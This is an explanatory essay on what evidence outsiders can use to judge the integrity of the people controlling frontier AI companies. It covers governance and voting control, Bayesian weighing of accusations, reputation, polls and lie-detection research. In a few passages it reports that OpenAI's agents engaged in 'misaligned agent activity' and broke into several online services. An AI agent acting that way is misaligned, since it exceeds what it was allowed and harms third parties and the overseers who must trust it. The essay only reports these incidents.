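# What Evidence Can Outsiders Use to Judge the Integrity of Those Controlling Frontier AI?

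## Who controls frontier AI and what outsiders need to know about them

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few people control the companies that build these systems. As of late 2026, the most influential are Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in February 2026. Legislators, directors, customers and job applicants act on what these people say publicly about how dangerous the technology is and what their companies do to keep it safe. Here, a leader is anyone with decisive influence over such a company, whether as chief executive, founder or controlling shareholder. An outsider is anyone who has to judge a leader without taking part in the company's daily work.

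Outsiders mostly cannot check what a company says about its AI systems, so they have to judge the people making the claims. When a system misbehaves, the company that runs it is usually the first to know, and it largely chooses what to tell the public and when. Around the start of October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity", meaning that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had acted in ways the company did not intend. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now the laboratories alone decide what to disclose and when. This slightly overstates the case, since independent researchers exposed at least one earlier incident, which OpenAI had reportedly known about for months. But outsiders cannot count on researchers to find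 such incidents, so most of the time they have little more than the company's word that a system is safe.

### Who holds control, and how

A chief executive usually answers to a board of directors elected by shareholders. Someone can therefore control a company through an executive post or through shareholder votes, and the board can take away only the post.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June ahead of its stock market listing, named Musk as founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and projected that he would hold about 82.4% of the votes once the shares were on sale. SpaceX has two classes of stock. Class A shares, the kind offered to the public, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders alone elect a majority of the board, and all shareholders together elect the rest, so Musk can choose every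 director. According to Fortune (2026), only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Overseers of investment funds protested in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to lose the job.

Zuckerberg's position at Meta is similar in kind. He founded the company, runs it as chief executive, and has held a majority of its votes since it went public in 2012. Shares with extra votes are common among American technology firms, and founders and insiders usually get 10 or even 20 votes a share (Fortune, 2026). Companies defend the arrangement as a way to let founders think long-term, while critics say it makes them less accountable. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that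 41% of all US flotations in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Because the arrangement is so common, a founder's voting control is weak evidence about that founder's character. It matters because a founder with more control can do more harm if their character turns out to be bad.

Hassabis is in a different position because DeepMind, which he co-founded and has long led as chief executive, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of its shareholder votes. Even if Hassabis makes a sincere promise about DeepMind's systems, keeping it can depend on the people who control Alphabet.

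Anthropic, which began trading publicly in November 2026, deliberately divides control. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister, Daniela Amodei, is president and chairs the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single "Class F" share held by an entity that the Amodeis and their five co-founders own. The share earns no money but carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many ordinary shares exist. Lichtenberg explained that if most of the co-founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of the public's shares. The share lapses once the entity has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

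That general vote, however, fills only three of Anthropic's seven board seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), drawing on the final prospectus, reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four directors, though one of those seats needs a further approval. The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when the company filed the prospectus. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined in June. Existing trustees choose new ones. On paper, directors whom the founders did not pick could outvote the founders and dismiss Amodei. It is unclear how well this arrangement would hold up under pressure, because the trust has had the right to elect four directors only since February 2026.

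A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group, and can replace any of them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation has this power even though it owned only 26% of the business after the reorganisation of October 2025. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%, but their shares do not elect the board. Altman's influence comes from his post as chief executive and his seat on the Foundation's board.

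The nonprofit is less separate from the business than it sounds. Under the 2025 arrangement, nearly all the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Two bank chiefs joined both boards in July 2026, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their appointment with a possible listing in 2027. The exceptions are two members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), attend the business's board only as observers without a vote. The Foundation added Christiano to its own board and the committee later.

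### What integrity and candour mean

People call a leader untrustworthy for different reasons, which research on organisations can help distinguish. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. That describes the position of anyone outside an AI company fairly well. The paper names three grounds for such trust: ability (competence in the matter at hand), benevolence (goodwill towards the person trusting) and integrity (the perception that the other party sticks to principles one finds acceptable).

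The word "acceptable" in this definition causes trouble when the subject is AI. Someone who believes that nobody should build these systems will find no leader's principles acceptable, and could deny integrity to all of them without examining their statements. Tony Simons's *Behavioral Integrity* (2002) offers a narrower concept, the perceived match between a manager's words and deeds, whatever the merit of the manager's principles. By this measure, a leader can score well by carrying out a ruthless plan as announced and badly by breaking promises for a noble cause.

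Integrity here means telling the truth and acting in line with what one says. Consistency between words and actions is not enough, because a leader who promises nothing definite can never break a promise, and one who lies about last year's test results may never do anything that contradicts the lie. Both works also describe what observers perceive, which can be wrong. A leader may seem consistent only because outsiders can't see what they do, or seem inconsistent after changing a plan openly and for good reasons.

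One of Amodei's statements shows how integrity differs from competence, good intentions and sound policy. ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he said the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Whether Anthropic's staff can tell when a system is safe is a question of competence, and whether Amodei wants a good outcome for humanity is a question about his intentions. People also disagree about pacing as a policy, which some think too timid and others needless, but their view of the policy shouldn't decide whether they think he is honest. To judge his integrity, an outsider needs to know whether he believed the statement when he made it, and whether Anthropic in fact waits when waiting is expensive.

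Integrity also requires candour, which means telling those entitled to know what they need to know, without misleading them by omission. A leader can fail at this even if every statement they make is true. It can be difficult to decide who is entitled to what. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing confidentially in June 2026 and had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making. Such secrecy is ordinary for a private company, but withholding the same figures from its own directors would be a failure of candour. It is harder to decide who should be told about safety incidents, because the people at risk may have no contract with the company or seat on its board that entitles them to the information.

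### A leader's honesty and a company's conduct

Inferring a leader's character from the company's record requires more evidence than people usually offer. If a company discloses an incident months late, its leader may have ordered the delay, but staff may also have withheld the news, lawyers may have argued about it, or nobody may have been responsible for deciding. According to Nolan, OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents. That admission is equally consistent with confusion and concealment. To judge Altman's honesty from OpenAI's late disclosure, outsiders would need to know when he learned of the incident and what he said or left out afterwards.

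Leaders can be responsible for a failure without having lied about it. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility for break-ins by its agents, a demand that would apply even if management had been entirely truthful. But leaders cannot plead ignorance indefinitely, because they decide what reports reach them, and choosing not to hear bad news bears on their candour.

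How much of a company's conduct outsiders should attribute to its leader also depends on the voting arrangements. Musk can replace any SpaceX director who opposes him, so outsiders can reasonably attribute to him a practice he knows about that continues for years. The inference is weaker for Hassabis, who answers to a parent company.

### What each kind of outsider can see, compel and decide

The public sees what companies publish, what journalists and researchers uncover, and what former staff are free to tell. A company that lists its shares must also file a prospectus and accounts, but buying those shares gives outsiders little power. Anthropic warned buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. Its large commercial partners Amazon and Google hold stakes of 14.6% and 13.4%, by Zinner's account, but their stock carries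 no general vote. Members of the public must decide whether to believe a safety claim, and then whether to use the product, take the job, buy the shares or press a politician for new rules.

A private person can force documents and testimony out of a company only by suing, which takes money and a claim that a court will hear. Musk had both when he sued to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) focuses on Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's remark during the May 2026 trial that the case came down to whom the jurors would believe. The jurors then found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The public had heard weeks of testimony about the honesty of two leaders, but the verdict did not resolve that question.

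Non-executive directors, who sit on a board without running the company, are much closer. They can ask for papers, question executives and commission an inquiry. Their main decision is whether to keep the chief executive. At OpenAI they also have a say over products. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reads the restructuring agreements as letting the Safety and Security Committee demand safeguards, including a halt to a model's release. It also points to Kolter's testimony in the Musk case that the committee had delayed releases. Because the group is a critic of OpenAI, this concession deserves some weight.

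Directors are in a weak position because most of what they know comes from the person they are judging. This makes a leader's candour towards the board very important, and a lack of it hard for the board to prove. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but he was back as chief executive within days. SpaceX's directors lack even the formal power to remove the leader. Both SpaceX and Anthropic count as "controlled companies" under Nasdaq rules, which lets them opt out of some requirements for independent directors. SpaceX told investors that it intends to rely on such exemptions.

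Governments see less of a company's daily work than its directors do, but they can compel it to disclose far more than the public can. In the autumn of 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to produce information, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, whom Nolan quoted, says California law also protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government or inside the company, but not those who go to the press or a private safety organisation.

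Officials tend to use these powers after something has gone wrong, and they have to know enough to ask. Approval can be a better moment to bargain. OpenAI completed its 2025 reorganisation only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and it made commitments about its governance in connection with their reviews. An agency that awards a contract, or grants a licence where the law requires one, has similar leverage because it can refuse to sign until it gets answers. Receiving a company's filings is a much weaker check. The SpaceX and Anthropic prospectuses both carry the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has not judged whether they are accurate or adequate.

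## How to weigh evidence of honesty, and the limits of reputation

An outsider judging a leader usually has only a few pieces of evidence, such as a former colleague's complaint, a promise that the company kept or broke, or an admiring magazine profile. Bayes' rule gives an easy way to calculate how far each piece should change the outsider's mind. It is harder to know where the evidence came from, because several pieces may share one origin, and someone may have selected them from a much larger set.

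### The odds rule

Before learning anything about a particular leader, an outsider needs a starting estimate of how likely such a person is to be dishonest. It should come from the base rate, meaning how common dishonesty is among comparable leaders. Bayes' theorem then gives the revision:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1:4. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the leader is dishonest than if the leader is honest. A ratio above 1 should raise suspicion, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged, however bad the evidence sounds. People tend to ask whether a story fits a dishonest leader but forget to ask how often it would circulate about an honest one.

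Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a leader misleads directors or regulators about things that would change their decisions. A credible former executive then reports seeing this happen. Honest leaders face such accusations too, because executives sometimes misunderstand things or hold grudges, so suppose the report is three times as likely if the leader is deceptive as if the leader is honest. The odds of deception rise from 1:4 to 3:4. This more than doubles the probability, to about 43%, but the leader is still more likely to be honest than not.

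If three more witnesses each describe a separate first-hand experience, also with a ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, the odds become 81:4, and the probability rises to 95%. But if all four are describing one file of complaints that they all read, they count as a single witness and the probability stays at 43%. Real witnesses have often seen some things themselves and heard the rest from one another, so the weight of their combined testimony falls somewhere in between. These numbers and those in the examples that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often AI leaders deceive their boards, or how often honest ones face false accusations.

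### Counting accusers

Independent witnesses can still mislead if nobody knows how many people the investigator asked. Suppose a leader has 200 former colleagues, of whom 5% would call the leader dishonest if the leader were honest, and 15% if the leader were dishonest. A journalist publishes an article in which eight former colleagues call the leader dishonest.

An honest leader in this example has ten such critics on average. A journalist who keeps telephoning until eight people have made the damning claim will therefore succeed about 79% of the time if the leader is honest, and almost always if the leader is dishonest. The ratio for the eight reports together is about 1.3, which raises the outsider's probability that the leader is dishonest from 20% to 24%. Multiplying a ratio of 3 for each of the eight reports would wrongly give 6,561.

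The weight of eight accusations depends on how many people the journalist approached and how they were chosen. If the journalist had picked 20 names at random and eight had called the leader dishonest, that result would be about 1,700 times as probable with a dishonest leader as with an honest one. If the journalist had reached all 200 and only eight had complained, the result would be strong evidence of honesty, because a dishonest leader would have about 30 critics on average and almost never as few as eight. A reader who knows only the number of accusers cannot tell these cases apart. Eight glowing testimonials from a company are just as hard to judge without knowing how many people it asked. Some of the 200 may also have signed agreements that stop them from speaking, which makes any count harder to interpret.

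### Goldman on how a novice can judge

*Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about something the layperson doesn't understand. Outsiders judging an AI leader face a similar problem, though Goldman is mainly concerned with competence and they also need to know whether the leader is telling the truth. He lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

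Arguments give outsiders limited help in judging honesty. Goldman separates "esoteric" statements, whose truth a novice cannot check, from "exoteric" ones, which a novice can. Most of what an AI company says about its internal tests is esoteric to the public. A novice can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other answers none, and may take that as a sign that the first side knows more. Goldman warns that this inference is delicate, because coaching can also make someone answer smoothly. Credentials help even less here, because there are no formal qualifications in honesty.

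Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices who can't judge an expert's statement when it is made can sometimes judge it later, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can assess it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can) at another. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Only specialists could assess it when he wrote, but anyone standing in the street there on the day will know whether it was right. Some claims about AI companies also become checkable later. When a leader says that a system passed its safety tests, outsiders can't check, but two years later a court exhibit or a published incident report may let them. Someone who kept a list of the leader's old statements could then mark which were true, though the results would be incomplete because many statements never become checkable.

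The part of the paper most useful for judging accusations concerns agreement. Let H be a claim, such as "this leader misled the board", and let X and Y be two people who believe it. Hearing that X believes H should move an outsider by the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

Hearing that Y believes it too multiplies this by a further ratio:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

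If Y is a blind follower of X, both halves of the further ratio equal 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman compares this to a guru whose disciples accept everything he teaches, so that a thousand disciples provide no more evidence than the guru alone. He extends the result to a Y who agrees with X only 80% of the time, or 40%. Y still adds nothing if Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Rumours work the same way, since hearing a story from a fourth person doesn't help if all four took it on trust from one source.

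Y's agreement with X adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Y may have seen the event separately, or may have started from X's account, looked for reasons it might be wrong, and found none. So a colleague who read the file of complaints and then compared it with her own emails counts as further evidence. A small group of independent people can therefore outweigh a large group of followers, which is why Goldman rejects simply counting how many people are on each side.

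David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that judging a claim by how many people believe it is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions holds in general. He argues that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that its failure matters for how people should treat rumours. Repetition can carry information in at least one ordinary way, because people choose whom to repeat. If a careful colleague passes on accounts only from people who have proved reliable before, her passing one on is a modest endorsement of its source. This makes her a discriminating reflector, so the example is consistent with Goldman's formula. But outsiders shouldn't dismiss a second-hand report as an echo before finding out how the person repeating it decides what to repeat.

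### Cheap talk and costly signals

Leaders' own words are also evidence, but mostly weak. Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs nothing to make and nobody can hold the speaker to it. Honest and dishonest leaders would both say "We take safety extremely seriously," for example, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. A costly signal is an act that a dishonest leader would find too costly to copy. The difference in cost between the two kinds of leader matters more than the total cost, because a sacrifice that both would willingly make doesn't help outsiders tell them apart.

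Amodei gave up little on the day he made his statement about pacing Anthropic's work. Holding back a finished model for months while competitors took Anthropic's customers would be a costly signal, though outsiders would still have to consider other motives. TechSpot reports that OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's "critical" cyber capabilities, soon after news that one of its models had broken into several online services. Delay costs revenue, so the decision is some evidence of sincere concern about safety. But releasing the model on schedule so soon after a public embarrassment would have hurt OpenAI too, and calling a product dangerously capable also advertises it. A leader with no interest in safety might have made the same announcement, which keeps the likelihood ratio fairly close to 1.

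Specific claims are better evidence of honesty than vague reassurance, which is safe for honest and dishonest leaders alike. A leader who names the test, the date and the result gives colleagues and later investigators something to contradict. Giving an outside body the power to block a release is stronger evidence still, because it is riskier, especially for a leader who expects to need to hide things from that body.

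### Reputation as second-hand evidence

A reputation is what people in general say about someone, and most of them have never met the person. It may summarise a good deal of real experience, but it usually omits the details an outsider would need to weigh it, such as who saw what and who only heard about it.

Repetition causes the most trouble. One anonymous remark can appear in a newspaper, then in a podcast that discusses the newspaper story, then in a book that cites both. By then it feels like common knowledge, and readers rarely trace it back to its source. On Goldman's analysis, the podcast and the book add no evidence unless someone involved did new reporting.

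Success distorts reputations as well. People who admire one quality in a person tend to credit that person with others, which psychologists call the "halo effect". When a founder's company grows tenfold, people see the founder as principled as well as clever, and if the company later collapses, they start to see the same habits as warning signs. Growth is reasonable evidence of ability, but very weak evidence of honesty in a business where lies can take years to surface.

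People who praise or criticise a leader may also have a stake in the leader's reputation. Investors and employees with shares gain when others admire the leader, while rivals gain from the opposite. Musk, who sued Altman, runs a competing AI company. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs which found that 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. That gap could appear without any researcher lying, and an investor who praises a chief executive may likewise be sincere. Companies also pay people to improve reputations by arranging friendly profiles and rehearsing executives for interviews. Goldman takes up the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that demeanour is an especially bad guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as there is for chief executives, who can afford the best coaching.

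Defamation law tends to keep accusations out of print. In England, a publisher who defends a statement as true has to prove it. In the United States, a public figure who sues has to prove that the statement was false and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Such cases are much harder to win, but a rich claimant can make even a hopeless one expensive to defend. Editors therefore drop accusations that they believe but cannot document, and a leader with a bad reputation in private may look spotless in the newspapers. An accusation that survives a lawyer's review deserves somewhat more weight. Praise gets no such review because it carries little risk of a lawsuit.

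Sam Bankman-Fried had an excellent reputation as a young executive. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which investors valued at $32 billion in early 2022. He appeared on magazine covers, testified before Congress on how to regulate his own industry, and said he would give away nearly all his money. FTX collapsed that November, when customers tried to withdraw deposits that he had diverted, largely to his own trading firm. He pleaded not guilty, but a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid* (McGreevy, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court has since upheld the conviction and 25-year sentence and refused him a new trial. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) adds that he applied for a presidential pardon in the same week.

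Bankman-Fried's admirers were numerous but not very independent. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, spent about eight months examining FTX before it invested. When it wrote the investment off, it said its belief in him had come from its dealings with him and from conversations with others. Many of those others were presumably relying on each other too. His good reputation was also weak evidence even before anyone knew about the missing money, because a fraud of that size only works if customers and investors trust the person running it. Among people who hold billions of dollars of other people's money, the frauds will be nearly as well regarded as the honest people, because those with bad reputations never get the deposits.

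Bad reputations can be just as wrong, as the British Post Office scandal showed. From 1999, sub-postmasters, the people who run local post office branches, began to find unexplained shortfalls in their accounts. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as theft. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting, and neighbours who had known them for decades came to see them as thieves. The figures came from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon had faults that could produce false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

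The errors in the sub-postmasters' case were the ones described above, although sub-postmasters are in a very different position from AI executives. Hundreds of apparently separate pieces of evidence all came from one faulty system, so together they were worth no more than the single file in the four-witness example. Many sub-postmasters have also testified that the Post Office's helpline staff told them nobody else was having the problem. If the sub-postmasters had known how many others were reporting shortfalls, the innocent explanation would have looked far more likely.

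### What polls of AI leaders measure

Several organisations polled Americans about AI and technology leaders during 2026, and the results are mostly bad for the leaders. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports a November Pew Research Center survey in which 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests. That was lower than for the other groups in the survey, though the question covered the whole technology industry.

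A Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults in May came closer to the question of honesty. Laughlin (2026) found in *The AI Trust Report* that 12% agreed that AI companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, while 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run these companies. At least 60% endorsed neither statement, and no more than 31% agreed with any favourable statement about AI companies, so the 12% figure does not mean that the other 88% distrust the leaders.

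Many survey respondents have barely heard of the people they are asked about. Sam Altman is probably the best-known person whose fame rests on AI. In Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), an April survey of 2,000 adults, 31% were unfamiliar with him, 24% had no view either way, 28% viewed him unfavourably and 18% favourably. In Laughlin's tracking data, 73% of adults had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, and 80% had none on xAI.

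This matters for reading a poll that CNBC and Generation Lab ran among just over 1,000 people aged 18 to 34. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, reports that most of them did not trust any of nine executives to act responsibly on AI. 71% distrusted Zuckerberg, 70% Musk and 69% Altman. TechSpot gives the shares who did trust each executive, and for these three the two shares add up to exactly 100%, so the published figures seem to leave no room for "don't know". Only 24% trusted Amodei, compared with 31% for Altman and 30% for Musk. Some respondents probably did not know who Amodei was and picked the cautious answer, so it would be rash to conclude that young Americans have examined his record and found it worse. Axios (2026) reports that his company, meanwhile, ranked 15th in a reputation survey of the 100 most visible brands.

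Opinions also vary with things unrelated to a leader's conduct. Axios reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. In Laughlin's data, adults earning over $100,000 trust AI companies to use AI responsibly by a margin of 11 points, and those earning under $50,000 distrust them by 22. Net trust in ChatGPT, the share who trust it minus the share who don't, is 80 points in Nigeria, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. Altman runs the company that makes ChatGPT in all three countries, so his honesty can't explain the differences between them.

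The poll questions also cover more than honesty. A respondent who thinks Zuckerberg describes his plans accurately, but hates the plans, would sensibly answer that he can't be trusted to act responsibly. These polls are therefore very weak evidence of whether a particular leader tells the truth, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Most respondents are reflecting news coverage, and any truth in that coverage is better taken from it directly. Politicians can still use the polls to estimate how much the public will resist when a company asks to be taken at its word.

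### Should outsiders ignore a known liar altogether?

In 2004 the British writer Dan Davies published a blog post about the business school lessons that had made him doubt the official case for the Iraq War. One lesson was that "fibbers' forecasts are worthless". Roblog's *Dan Davies's one-minute MBA* (2023) summarises the rule as not trusting anything said by someone who has proved to be a liar. Davies himself was stricter in one respect, since he thought that doubts about a forecaster's integrity were enough to rule out using the forecasts, even as a starting point for adjustment.

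Adjusting for dishonesty fails when a claim doesn't vary with the truth. If a manager always overstates profits by 20%, colleagues can correct for it. But a manager who wants a project approved will give whatever figure gets it approved. If the company requires a 15% return, the forecast will be a little over 15%, whether the true prospect is 14% or a total loss. Colleagues can't correct this forecast because it depends on the company's approval rules, not on the project's prospects. In Goldman's terms, the manager is as likely to make the claim when it is false as when it is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

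The rule goes too far when the lying is only suspected. Suppose a leader says that a new system passed its safety tests, and an outsider would otherwise have put the chance of that at 50%. An honest leader says this only if it is true, and a deceiver says it regardless. If there is a 20% chance that the leader is a deceiver, the statement raises the probability that the system passed to 83%. If the chance is 43%, the probability rises to 70%, and if it is 95%, to only 51%. Davies is therefore very nearly right about proven liars, but "doubts" cover everything from a passing rumour to near certainty, and outsiders who ignored every statement from anyone they doubted would lose a lot of usable information.

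Even a proven liar's words can be informative when lying would gain the speaker nothing. An admission that damages the speaker is fairly credible, because liars seldom make up things that embarrass them. A claim that others can soon check is safer to believe than one about the distant future. If someone who habitually exaggerates says that a product has a million users, it probably has no more than a million. Outsiders can also assess an argument on its merits if they can check its premises independently. A dishonest leader's claim that a system is safe may still be true, so disregarding it doesn't mean concluding that the system is unsafe.

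The rule is also hard to apply because outsiders must decide who counts as a fibber. Forecasts fail for innocent reasons, above all optimism, and a leader who promised a product by June and delivered it in December may have believed the promise. To establish a lie, an outsider needs evidence of what the leader knew at the time. Another reason for caution is that the rule became famous because Davies turned out to be right about Iraq, and nobody has collected the cases in which people ignored a known liar who was telling the truth. His companion advice, that companies should audit finished projects against the original forecasts, is easier to accept, since companies that never do so will keep receiving dishonest forecasts.

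### How much proof a decision needs

Whether a 43% chance of deception is a lot depends on what the outsider has to decide. There are two possible mistakes, trusting a deceiver and acting against an honest person, and they rarely cost the same. Acting makes sense once the probability of dishonesty exceeds

cost of acting against an honest leader / (that cost + cost of trusting a dishonest one)

If trusting a deceiver would be nine times as bad as wrongly restraining an honest leader, the threshold for restraint is a 10% chance that the leader is deceptive. If the reverse were true, the threshold would be 90%.

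Legal systems follow roughly this pattern. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because imprisoning an innocent person is such a serious wrong. Most civil claims need only be shown to be more likely true than not, so the 43% probability from the single witness in the worked example would fall just short. Investigators can begin with much less evidence. For example, California's attorney general did not have to show that anyone at OpenAI had lied before serving his subpoena.

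For a board, dismissing a chief executive lies somewhere between these. A chief executive has no right to the job comparable to a defendant's right to liberty, so directors needn't wait for proof that would satisfy a criminal court. But a mistaken dismissal can wreck a company and an innocent person's career, so directors who act on four reports should at least find out whether all four people read the same file. Asking an independent organisation to repeat a company's safety tests does much less harm to an honest leader, who loses some time and money. If the technology is as dangerous as the leaders themselves say, even the 20% starting estimate is ample reason to ask. High stakes justify requesting such tests on weaker evidence, but they don't make the evidence stronger, so an outsider with good reason to demand an audit may still have no good reason to call anyone a liar.

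## What research shows about predicting dishonesty

Psychologists and economists have spent decades looking for signs of dishonesty, from a nervous manner to a criminal record. The signs people rely on most, how someone looks and sounds, are close to useless. Some kinds of record predict misconduct, but most of the people they flag have done nothing wrong.

### Judging from demeanour

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. The judges mostly watched or listened to strangers, had no training or equipment, and had to decide on the spot. They were right 54% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

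The judges labeled 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 to use in the odds rule. An outsider who thinks there is a 20% chance that a leader is lying, and then gets a bad feeling from the leader's manner, should raise that estimate to about 23%.

Watching a speaker's face adds almost nothing to people's ability to detect lies. Judges who saw video without sound were right 50.5% of the time, and in direct comparisons they did worse than judges who only read a transcript. Judges who read transcripts did about as well as those who saw video with sound, so an outsider who reads an interview loses little by not watching it. Speakers who badly wanted to be believed also looked more dishonest, whether or not they were lying. In silent video, judges rated 54% of speakers with little at stake as truthful, but only 47% of those with a strong motive to convince.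 A chief executive testifying before a jury has a strong motive to convince, and so may look dishonest even when telling the truth. The experiments that varied preparation time found planned lies harder to spot than spontaneous ones.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo found that police officers, judges, auditors and other presumed experts did no better than other people who judged the same statements. Aamodt and Custer's *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (2006) reached the same conclusion from 108 studies with 16,537 subjects, and found that people who were confident in their judgments were no more accurate than those who were hesitant. A few individuals score much higher than average, but Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a follow-up by Bond and DePaulo in which the best scores, around 75%, were no higher than chance would produce among so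 many people.

Bond and DePaulo found that accuracy in detecting lies also stays within a few points of 50% when the stakes are high or the people have known each other a long time. These results are more relevant to an executive deceiving a board than results from students telling small lies to strangers. But they cover only judgments made in real time without aids, so they don't apply to a director who later compares what the chief executive said with the company's emails.

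### Judging from words

If transcripts are as good as video, software may find signs of lying in them that people miss. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, tested this on earnings calls, in which executives discuss quarterly results with financial analysts. They used chief executives' remarks from 17,150 calls and chief financial officers' remarks from 16,032, all from 2003 to 2007. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later restated (corrected) that quarter's accounts in a way that looked serious. They counted words in categories that earlier research had linked with lying.

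The models beat random guessing by 6–16% on calls that were not used to build them. Deceptive chief executives and finance chiefs both used phrases such as "you know" and "everybody knows" more often. For a chief executive, 29 more of these phrases, about 1% of the words in a typical call, were associated with nearly double the odds of deception. Deceptive chief executives also used more extremely positive words and fewer anxious ones, while deceptive finance chiefs used more negations. Because the pattern differs even between two executives on the same call, it would be unwise to treat any of these as a general sign of lying.

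The labels are the study's weak point, because Larcker and Zakolyukina assumed that executives knew the accounts were wrong. An executive who sincerely read out a bad number was therefore labeled deceptive. The share of chief executives' calls labeled deceptive also depended heavily on the definition, ranging from 13.6% under the loosest to 1.6% under the strictest, which required enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

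More recent work suggests that such models may recognise types of company rather than lies. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) compared 109 calls that came before restatements with 218 calls by similar companies that did not restate. Each model was scored by how often it ranked the restating company above its matches, with 0.5 meaning chance. A model using the text of the calls scored 0.63, while one using only public facts, such as the company's size, its losses and a recent change of auditor, scored 0.65. Adding the text to those facts produced no detectable gain, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful one (the interval runs from -0.05 to 0.11). Much of the signal in the text came from companies connected with shell companies that had listed to buy a private business. Without those cases, the text model scored 0.56, no longer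 clearly better than chance.

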